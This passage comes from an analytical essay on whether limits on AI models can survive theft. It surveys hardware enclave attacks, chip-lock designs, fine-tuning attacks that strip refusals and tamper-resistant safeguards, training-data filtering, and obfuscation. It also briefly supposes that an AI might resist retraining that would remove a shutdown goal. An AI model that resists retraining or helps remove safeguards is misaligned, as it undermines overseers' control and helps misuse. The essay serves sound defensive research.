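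Two further results show how widely the difficulty of attacking hardware varies. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on an AMD server processor that needs no physical access. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) concerns a Raspberry Pi microcontroller with security features.

| Attack | Access needed | Published cost | What the researchers obtained |
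|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An Intel server's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
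| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Forged attestations and the contents of protected memory on Intel servers |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (2026) | Software only | No special hardware | A root secret on which the processor's attestations depend |
| Attack on the RP2350 microcontroller (2026) | Physical access and destructive preparation of the chip | About $250,000 of laboratory equipment | A secret from the chip's permanent memory |

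The $159 for DDRop covers parts but not assembly or research, and the research took nine people at three universities and Google. But someone who repeats a published attack avoids most of that extra cost. Defenders have also overestimated equipment costs before. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

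For a self-limiting AI, the forged attestations may matter more than the leaked data. Chuang and colleagues used an attestation from a different computer to pass Nvidia's check for protected computing while running programs with no protection. If a developer sent the one-year model only to machines that passed such a check, a thief could pass it and receive the weights on a machine that ignored the expiry date.

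### What the chipmakers promised

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks and that it did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the newer attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise said that physical attacks are out of scope, and that it therefore plans no fix.

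The companies can fairly reply that they expect whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines. But De Meulemeester and colleagues note that people buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the machines and can open them. A limit on AI that is meant to bind the hardware's owner needs the same protection, which Intel and AMD decline to promise. The attacks therefore show that a developer can't rely on today's enclaves for this purpose, but not that the chipmakers tried to stop a determined owner and failed.

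According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's older enclave for consumer processors resisted this class of attack, but the company has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The server version gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Large AI models need a lot of fast memory, so AI chips face an acute form of the same trade-off.

Existing servers will stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update can't change the memory encryption, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that it was unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust fix in hardware. Intel recommends a stronger encryption mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop can still forge an attestation for the attacker's own program in that mode. However, Amir reported in November 2026, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that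 AMD was building protection against physical attack into silicon.

The Raspberry Pi microcontroller gives some idea of what a chipmaker can achieve by taking responsibility for defending against physical attack. The company has run public hacking challenges since 2024, and it revised the chip after the first round of findings. Ledger Donjon broke the revised version, but needed laboratory equipment costing about 1,500 times as much as the parts for DDRop. That ratio is a poor guide to the cost per chip, because the two attacks are very different and a laboratory can reuse its equipment or rent it out. Still, a state or a large company could easily afford the equipment, while most thieves couldn't.

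### An enclosure around the whole chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG that is meant to withstand attacks even by states. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with all of its memory and a second processor that enforces the rules. All data going in or out would pass through the second processor, which could block or encrypt it.

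The rules could require an unexpired licence for large computations, limit the size of training runs, or encrypt a model's weights so that only particular sealed chips could use them. The owner couldn't change the rules alone, because an update would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties. The chip would also stop working unless it received an update every few months. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

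Sealing the memory inside the enclosure directly addresses attacks like Battering RAM and DDRop, which reach memory outside the processor. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure first, so the design's physical security depends largely on the enclosure. Sealing also creates problems that a bank card doesn't have. Technicians couldn't replace a faulty memory module without breaking the seal, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

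Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they are "still uncertain" how much security it can achieve. They call for research into whether it can be secure enough without making the chips much slower or more expensive. They expected development to take several years. They were also building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. A prototype like that can show that the parts work together, but not that the enclosure can withstand an attack by a state.

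### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch, proposed in September 2025, spreads the lock throughout the chip. Each of its thousands of security blocks controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or passing messages. A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It adds to the allowance when it receives a valid licence, subtracts one for each operation, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. This resembles Aguirre's token scheme, but with thousands of locks.

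A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of them. Petrie argues that using many blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage of having to find only one mistake, because the attacker has to defeat all or most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks in the main design also contain no secret worth extracting, since they hold only a public key, which can check a licence but can't create one.

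Suppose an attacker can disable a single block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of disabling them all without damage is about 37%. With 10,000 blocks, it is about one in 22,000, so the attacker would ruin almost every chip.

The most doubtful part of the calculation is its assumption that each block fails independently. If all the blocks share a design flaw or a backdoor added at the factory, an attacker who knows about it may be able to switch them all off together. Stealing the authority's signing key would also let an attacker bypass every block at once. Petrie's countermeasures include using several block designs on the same chip, taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes, and giving each batch different keys.

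The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project by a non-state group that has about $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a group could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, which is more than AI chips usually cost. The lock would therefore have to be very expensive to defeat. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a separate, "ambitious" threat model, and notes that such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips.

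The case for the off-switch is based on an analysis of its design, which considers only the attacks its designer thought of. A better test would be to manufacture some chips and offer skilled attackers a large reward for unlocking them, as Raspberry Pi did with its much simpler device. The off-switch also controls only who can use the chip and does not keep a model's weights confidential.

### Breaking one chip or ten thousand

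The cost of an attack, whether $159 or $250,000, often matters less than how many times the thief has to carry it out. The thief may need to do it only once, to get a key that unlocks the weights, or on every chip, to remove a licence lock.

Chuang and colleagues needed to attack only one machine to get a key that could undo the confidentiality of a whole network. The network, Secret, runs private contracts on a blockchain and protected them with a single master key that all of its validating machines shared. Once the researchers had that key, the intact enclaves on the other machines could no longer keep the contracts private.

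Giving each chip its own key doesn't protect the weights of an AI model, because the decrypted weights are the same on every chip. Even if 10,000 chips all use different keys, a thief has to open only one. Separate keys do work for a password or a licence, since what the thief learns from one chip is useless on another. Spreading a large model over several chips helps a little, because the thief then needs all the pieces.

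Suppose a thief wants to run the one-year model on 10,000 chips after it has expired. Working out how to open a chip costs $1 million, and opening each one costs another $5,000. A replacement chip costs $30,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the two kinds of protection differ.

| What the thief has to defeat | Chips to open | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the weights, with a full copy on each chip | 1 | About $1 million |
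| Encryption of the weights, with the model spread over 16 chips | 16 | About $1.1 million |
| A lock on every chip | 10,000 | $51 million |
| A lock on every chip, if one attempt in five ruins the chip | 12,500 | About $139 million, including $75 million for replacements |

The ruined chips cost more than all the labor of opening them, which is a good reason to put security circuits right beside the circuits the chip needs to work. Opening chips also takes a thief time. If a team can open one chip a day, 100 teams would need 100 days to open 10,000.

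A thief who wants to run only a single copy, on 16 chips, pays much less. Opening the chips costs about $80,000, on top of the $1 million for working out the method. If someone else has already published the method, the total may be only $80,000. Locks on individual chips are therefore much better at preventing large-scale use, such as training a new model or running thousands of copies, than at preventing a single dangerous use. Petrie's stated aim is to protect fleets of more than 10,000 chips.

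Forged attestations fall in between. A thief who breaks one server can take its attestation key and use it to vouch for many unprotected machines. But the developer can limit the damage by rejecting that key once the theft is discovered, or by accepting only particular machines from the start.

### Guards, inspectors and seals

The physical attacks on server enclaves all require someone to reach the server. If it stays in a guarded building, only people who can get inside can carry out these attacks, and they have to do so without anyone noticing. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could still get access: a technician or contractor could use their access to the racks, someone could tamper with the server on its way to the data centre, or a government could legally compel the owner to grant it access.

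Guards help more against attacks that need longer physical access to the hardware. DDRop needs only one short visit to add a circuit board, and the rest is done through software, so a guard has to prevent that visit or somebody has to find the board afterwards. The attack on the Raspberry Pi microcontroller needed a laboratory and destructive preparation of the chip. A similar attack on an AI chip in a guarded data centre would mean removing the chip, and a daily count would show that it was missing. Protection that takes a week to defeat may therefore be almost worthless in a customer's workshop but very useful in a building where someone checks every day. Guards and seals don't stop attacks that need only software, such as the one on EPYC Milan.

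Inspectors can't examine every chip closely, but they can check a random sample. Suppose they check 300 chips out of 10,000 and always recognise an altered one. If a thief has unlocked 100 of the chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the thief has opened a single chip to get the weights, the chance of finding it is only 3%, and the thief already has the weights by then. Inspection is therefore a good defence for limits that a thief has to break on every chip, but a poor one for secrets such as weights.

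Inspectors also have to recognise tampering. Smith and Weingart doubted that affordable tamper-evident seals would work against the dedicated adversaries that might target a high-end device. They feared that someone could open, modify and reassemble a device well enough to fool even trained analysts. If the inspectors in the example recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, their chance of catching the thief with 100 chips falls from 95% to about 78%. That chance would still seriously deter anyone who would lose a data centre if caught.

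Industry has responded to the attacks on enclaves mostly by trying to establish where a machine is. Intel suggests that owners show which machines they control, so customers can judge how well those machines are protected. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* both propose backing up an enclave's attestation with evidence about the data centre or organisation behind it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

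Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also extend its checks by requiring specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use software that verifies the location and identity of its chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are where they should be. These measures are mainly meant to prevent smuggling, but inspectors could also look for broken seals during the visits.

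All of this makes the developer depend on whoever runs the building. That is fine if the threat is a burglar or a dishonest technician, but not if it is the operator, who employs the guards. Two rival states that agreed to limit their AI would have this problem, since neither would trust the other's guards. They would need inspectors from both sides, or hardware such as FlexHEG that was secure against the state that owned it.

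### When the customer has the device

A customer who owns the device faces no guards, chip counts or inspections, and can spend as long as necessary on an attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses enclaves in networks that anyone can join, where the person running the machine may also be the attacker.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Guards and visits can't help with chips that nobody can find. A remote off command can't help either, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from signals. Petrie's design therefore makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving licences. A smuggler could use each chip for a few days or weeks before having to unlock it. That is probably the best a limit can do when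 nobody knows who has the chip, and it works only if the makers built in the lock before the chips disappeared.

Keeping the weights secret is much harder when customers have the hardware, because the chances of a break-in add up across devices and one published copy is enough to expose the weights. Suppose a developer ships the one-year model inside 10,000 devices, and each customer independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of extracting the weights during that year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If better hardware makes each success ten times less likely, the chance is still almost 10%.

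## Whether limits can be trained into a model so that they cannot be removed

Once a customer or a thief has extracted a model's weights, and no secret key locks them, the only limits left are those in the weights themselves. The pessimists' third premise is that the thief can remove these too and keep the AI's abilities. Open-weight models are a good test of this premise because anyone who downloads one can, like a thief, alter a complete copy in private as many times as they like. The evidence strongly supports the premise for trained refusals. Researchers have had more success with leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, though an attacker may still be able to teach the model that knowledge.

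### Why fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Later fine-tuning teaches it to refuse dangerous requests but removes very little of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of abilities that are still there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes safety training the same way.

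Suppose a model knows how to break into a certain kind of computer, and its developer has trained it to decline when anyone asks how. A thief only has to get the model to answer, which takes far less training than teaching it the knowledge did. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model give harmful answers.

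OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. After the researchers trained the model further, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its abilities on general tests.

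They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own tests, the resulting model was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. On four outside biology tests, the two models did about equally well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the model by what it could do without its refusals, which is also the right way to judge a model that someone might steal. But these results give no reassurance about models much more capable than o3.

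In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model, they searched for the version of each attack that produced the most harmful answers while reducing the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They graded the answers from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74.

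The 10% condition matters because the third premise is that the thief keeps the model's abilities. Without that condition, some attacks ruined the model. One model complied with harmful requests, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%, making it much less useful. The results with the condition show that attackers can avoid such damage. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models seem no harder to tamper with.

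### Training a model to resist later training

Developers could try to make the safeguards harder to train away. The best-known early method, TAR (for "tamper attack resistance"), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Tamirisa and colleagues first trained a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material, then trained it against simulated attacks. In each round, they fine-tuned a copy of the model as an attacker would, measured how harmful the result was, and adjusted the original so that the same attack would work less well. They reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights), although one of their 28 test attacks largely succeeded.

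Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, on the models their inventors published. The TAR model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues then ran three of the original attacks five times each. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before it was protected. The original researchers had reported the average over their 28 attacks as the main result, but a thief can keep the model from the most successful attempt.

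Qi and colleagues also trained the protected models on harmless material. This largely restored the TAR model's score on dangerous biology, and 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Unrelated data can't bring back knowledge that a model has lost, so the two methods had hidden the knowledge they were supposed to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) comes to the same conclusion about "unlearning" methods in general, and mentions leading ones that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

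Qi and colleagues compare such defences to burglar-resistant safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for AI models would be useful because a developer could match it to a threat model. But a rating of 5,000 training steps is of little use if a slightly different attack needs far fewer.

Some of these failures may have a mathematical explanation. Many defences make the model learn slowly, so that an attacker needs more training steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of these defences with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The class includes their own new method, which does slow training when nobody is trying to defeat it. They conclude that future defences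 will have to do more than slow learning. Their tests also put TAR's resistance well below earlier estimates. In the faster runs, a TAR model's score on dangerous biology rose from 29% to over 60% in about 70 steps.

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR alongside SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. That would be close to ideal for a self-limiting AI, because a thief who removed the limit would also ruin the stolen model. A commenter on Dan Braun's post had hoped for something similar. But SEAM only causes this damage if the attacker fine-tunes the model. Two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger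 attack succeeded 73% of the time against a model protected by SEAM and 26% against the same model protected by TAR.

The most encouraging recent results come from training models against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks than was practical with earlier methods. It saves computation by using each simulated attack for many defensive updates instead of one. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, after fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the version with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of the requests in a standard test, and the version trained with PATCHER complied with 18%. With another dataset, the figures were 76% and 71%. A thief can choose the dataset, so the second result is the better guide to how well PATCHER would protect a stolen model.

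Resistance to training may still be worth having against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, and Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, all the defended models in that experiment scored at least 0.82. A defence like this could keep a customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work from accidentally weakening its refusals. It would probably do little to stop anyone skilled enough to steal a leading model.

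The defence can also make the model less capable. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a model with TAR scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Some of the difference arose because the model with TAR didn't answer in the requested format, but it also got more questions wrong.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns what a thief might want from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small AI classifier then decided which of them to remove.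 The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main stage of training. Running the keyword search and classifier together took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

Testing whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge turned out to be difficult. On the standard test of dangerous biology, choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess, and also used a version that didn't show the answer options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities were as good as the unfiltered model's.

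The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, also didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

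The experiment shows why a missing ability is different from a restrained one. If a model has been trained not to use an ability it has, a thief only has to undo that training, whereas the thief would have to teach the model an ability it never acquired.

That may not be very expensive. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which O'Brien and colleagues say isn't a very large amount of training. They think good data may be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions for their experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to put together. If $200,000 of data were enough to restore a missing ability, the thief would pay about a thousandth of a leading model's development cost or less. That could deter a small criminal group, but an intelligence service could easily afford it.

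A thief can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The filtered models answered dangerous biology questions well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. A thief who can easily find such a passage could read it without the AI's help, so this weakness matters more if the AI can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds. Adding another safeguard made the models much worse at using such passages, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived a combined attack.

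More precise filters may do better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave biology intact. The largest filtered models scored about the same as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also worked better as the models got larger, although the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

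Rathi and Radford describe the effect as a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The figure measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how much computing a thief would need to teach it. In their tests of resistance to fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

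Mild filtering seems to achieve much less. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained on the full amount, and found little difference in biology. A model can apparently learn a subject well from half the usual material, so a filter has to remove nearly all of it.

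### How quickly a model can learn what it lacks

A model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost at once. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model multiplies its input by a single weight, *a*. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is the input itself. If *a* = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model gets every answer right.

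The model lacked the ability but already had everything needed to acquire it. A large model that has learned ordinary biology may be in a similar position with the dangerous parts of biology, because harmless textbooks contain much of what it would need to learn them. The one-weight example shows that a developer can't prove a model is hard to retrain just by proving that the dangerous information is missing, though it can't show how often real models are in this position.

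Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also re-examined O'Brien and colleagues' models. The same neural network can be written with different sets of weights that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. They compared the strictly filtered model with the unfiltered one over 293 training updates, then repeated the test with the filtered model rewritten in a form that learns faster.

| Model | Score on the questions used for training | Score on new questions |
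|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in a faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the filtered model's resistance disappeared. On new questions, which better measure whether the model has learned the subject, its disadvantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. The researchers suggest in their introduction that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering, but in their discussion they say only that it can't guarantee resistance by itself and may still be useful. The results support the more cautious conclusion, since the runs were much shorter than the original 10,000 steps and there were only three for each version. Still, the results suggest that some of the advantage in the original experiment came from the form in which the weights happened to be written.

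### Whether the proposed limits are missing abilities or restraints

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text haven't reliably become harder to corrupt, and have sometimes become easier to trick. They suspect that filtering can prevent precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of training documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

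Most proposals for self-limiting AI that put the limit in the weights depend on a tendency:

| Limit | What a thief gets with the weights | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown-seeking goal | All the AI's abilities, with a goal of switching itself off | Restraint |
| Shutdown safety valve | All the abilities, with the same goal if training put it there | Restraint |
| BoMAI's short-term goal | The ability to plan, with no interest in reward after the episode | Restraint |
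| Expiry date trained into the model | All the abilities, with a habit of stopping after the date | Restraint |
| Dangerous material filtered out of the training data | A model that lacks some knowledge | Missing ability |
| Clock, geofence or token lock in the hardware | All the abilities | Neither, because the limit is outside the weights |

The experiments described here tested refusals and knowledge, not shutdown goals or expiry dates. Refusals are the closer comparison to a shutdown goal, because both leave the AI's other abilities in place. But a refusal is an exception to what the model normally does, while a final goal is supposed to guide everything it does. A goal trained in from an early stage might be much more closely tied to the AI's abilities, and removing it might do more damage. The AI might also resist retraining, as Goldstein and Robinson suggest.

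The thief can train the AI directly to do what they want, without understanding the shutdown goal or finding where it is in the weights. If the AI resists or switches itself off, they can start again from a saved copy. Until someone tests a model with a deeply trained shutdown goal, it seems safest to assume that a capable thief could train the goal away, as attackers already do with refusals.

However, the thief couldn't be certain that the goal was gone. If fine-tuning usually adds a wrapper over what is already in a model, the thief's fine-tuning may only hide the shutdown goal. Harmless training revived abilities that TAR and RepNoise had hidden, so later training might also revive the goal. That would be a serious problem for a thief who needed the AI to work reliably for years, but not for one who wanted to use it once.

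An expiry date in the weights is also weak because weights don't contain a clock. The model has to work out the date from what its holder tells it or from the material it reads, and a thief who runs the one-year model offline controls both.

A developer who wants a limit to survive theft should therefore consider what knowledge the AI doesn't need. Leaving out dangerous knowledge is easiest when it is specialised and irrelevant to the AI's job. A model that helps with tax returns doesn't need virology, for example. It is much harder with hacking, which relies on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming, or with manipulation, which relies on understanding people. Rathi and Radford removed medicine while keeping most of biology, so developers can sometimes separate neighbouring subjects. But removing a model's ability to recognise security flaws will also make it worse at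 fixing them.

AI may also make missing knowledge easier to restore. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has a model that can do the necessary engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of raising the attacker's costs. The same model might help produce the training data that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle. A thief who has removed the limits from one model could use it to help remove them from the next.

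## Whether cryptography can protect a model that runs on an attacker's machine

Thieves can train the limits out of a model only if they can read and change its weights. Tamper-resistant hardware uses casings and sensors to guard against this, but a well-equipped attacker may get past them. Cryptographers have looked for a mathematical alternative that would let people run a program on an ordinary computer without being able to read the program. Standard encryption isn't enough, because the computer has to decrypt a program before running it, and its owner can then copy the decrypted version.

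### Programs that run but reveal nothing

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but its code is unintelligible. Software companies have used informal obfuscators for decades, often to stop customers from modifying games. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, notes that people regularly break these and compares them to the Caesar cipher, an ancient code that shifts every letter along the alphabet.

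A reliable obfuscator would solve much of the retraining problem. A developer could combine a model with a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, then obfuscate the two as a single program. A thief would have a working copy but couldn't remove the filter or access the weights to fine-tune them.

In 2001, a group of cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can do this perfectly for every program. The revised version of their paper, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, sets three conditions for an obfuscator *O*:

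- The obfuscated program *O*(*P*) computes the same function as the original program *P*.
- *O*(*P*) is at most polynomially longer and slower than *P*, meaning that its length and running time stay below some fixed power of the original's.
- *O*(*P*) is a "virtual black box". Whatever an attacker can efficiently work out from its code, someone could also work out efficiently by sending inputs to *P* and reading the outputs.

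To make the last condition exact, let *A* be any efficient attack that examines the obfuscated code and outputs 1 or 0, for yes or no. There must be an efficient procedure *S* that knows only the length of *P* and can only query it, but outputs 1 almost equally often:

|Pr[*A* outputs 1 after examining *O*(*P*)] − Pr[*S* outputs 1 after querying *P*]| ≤ ε

Here ε has to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program gets longer. The theorem is that no efficient *O* meets all three conditions for every program. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time can't do it.

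The proof uses a program designed to leak information about itself. Program C contains a random 128-bit password and a random 128-bit reply. It outputs the reply when given the password and zeros otherwise. Program D contains the same two strings but takes another program as input. D runs that program on the password and outputs 1 if it returns the reply.

Someone who can only query C and D has practically no chance of guessing the password, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can tell them apart by feeding each one to D, which outputs 1 for C and almost certainly 0 for the all-zeros program. Scrambling the code doesn't help, because the scrambled C must still give the right reply and the scrambled D must still recognise it. Barak and colleagues then merge C and D into one program with a switch, so that an attacker can run one half on the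 other. They also construct programs whose complete original code anyone can recover from any working version.

### What the theorem leaves open

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody builds a language model to recognise its own code and reveal a secret. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out protecting a particular program, such as one AI model. Cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate some very simple programs, such as one that checks a password.

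The theorem still applies if a developer obfuscates only neural networks. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Barak and colleagues found counterexamples among shallow circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, much like a simple artificial neuron. So no perfect obfuscator works for every neural network, and a developer would need to argue that its own model can be obfuscated.

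Some programs are also trivial to obfuscate. If someone can reconstruct a program exactly by querying it, the reconstruction reveals nothing that the answers didn't. This meets the definition, but it doesn't protect a developer whose rivals can learn everything they want from the model's answers.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their theorem doesn't rule out. It requires that when two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, if one program doubles a number by adding it to itself and another of the same size multiplies it by two, such an attacker couldn't tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

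This definition doesn't guarantee that any particular information stays hidden. One obfuscator that meets it, though far too slow to use, lists all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function. If the original is that circuit, the obfuscator outputs it unchanged.

However, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would be about as good as any obfuscator that can exist. Suppose some unknown method could turn a model into a protected version that hides its weights. The protected version and the original compute the same function, so if both are padded to the same length, an attacker can't tell their indistinguishability-obfuscated versions apart. An attacker who could extract a secret from the obfuscated original could therefore also extract it from the protected version, by obfuscating that version first. So if the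 unknown method hides the weights, indistinguishability obfuscation does too. But nobody has shown that any method can hide a language model's weights in this way.

For years, cryptographers could base this kind of obfuscation only on informal arguments or newly invented assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from four assumptions that other researchers had already studied. One is that it's hard to solve large systems of linear equations when each equation contains a small random error, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Another concerns bilinear maps, which are functions on certain mathematical groups. Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that if all four problems are hard enough, anyone can obfuscate any program of reasonable size in this sense.

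Their result settled a major theoretical question, but nobody can use it on an AI model. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, puts the running time of such schemes above λ^10, where λ measures the security level and is usually 100 or 120. With λ at 100, that is more than 10^20, and he describes the actual running times as longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer scheme called diamond iO is much faster, but he still considers it infeasible today, and it relies on assumptions that have been tested much less. He thinks a few more optimisations might make it practical for some uses. Running a language model is unlikely to be among the first, because it takes billions of calculations for each word.

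### Why an obfuscated model can't keep an expiry date by itself

Even fast, perfect obfuscation would have trouble with the one-year model. Buterin points out that an obfuscated program can't reliably keep track of anything that changes, such as a bank balance, because it can't prevent people from copying it. If a developer limited a model to 1,000 answers, a thief could save a fresh copy and return to it after the 999th.

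The program also has no clock. It could require a date signed by a trusted authority, but the thief could keep reusing a signed date from month two. The developer would have to require a new signature for each question and stop signing after twelve months. After that, the thief could repeat old questions but couldn't ask new ones. The developer wouldn't need to run the model or read the questions, since it could sign a cryptographic hash of each one. But it would need to keep a signing service online and protect the signing key, as with Aguirre's tokens.

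### Computing on encrypted weights

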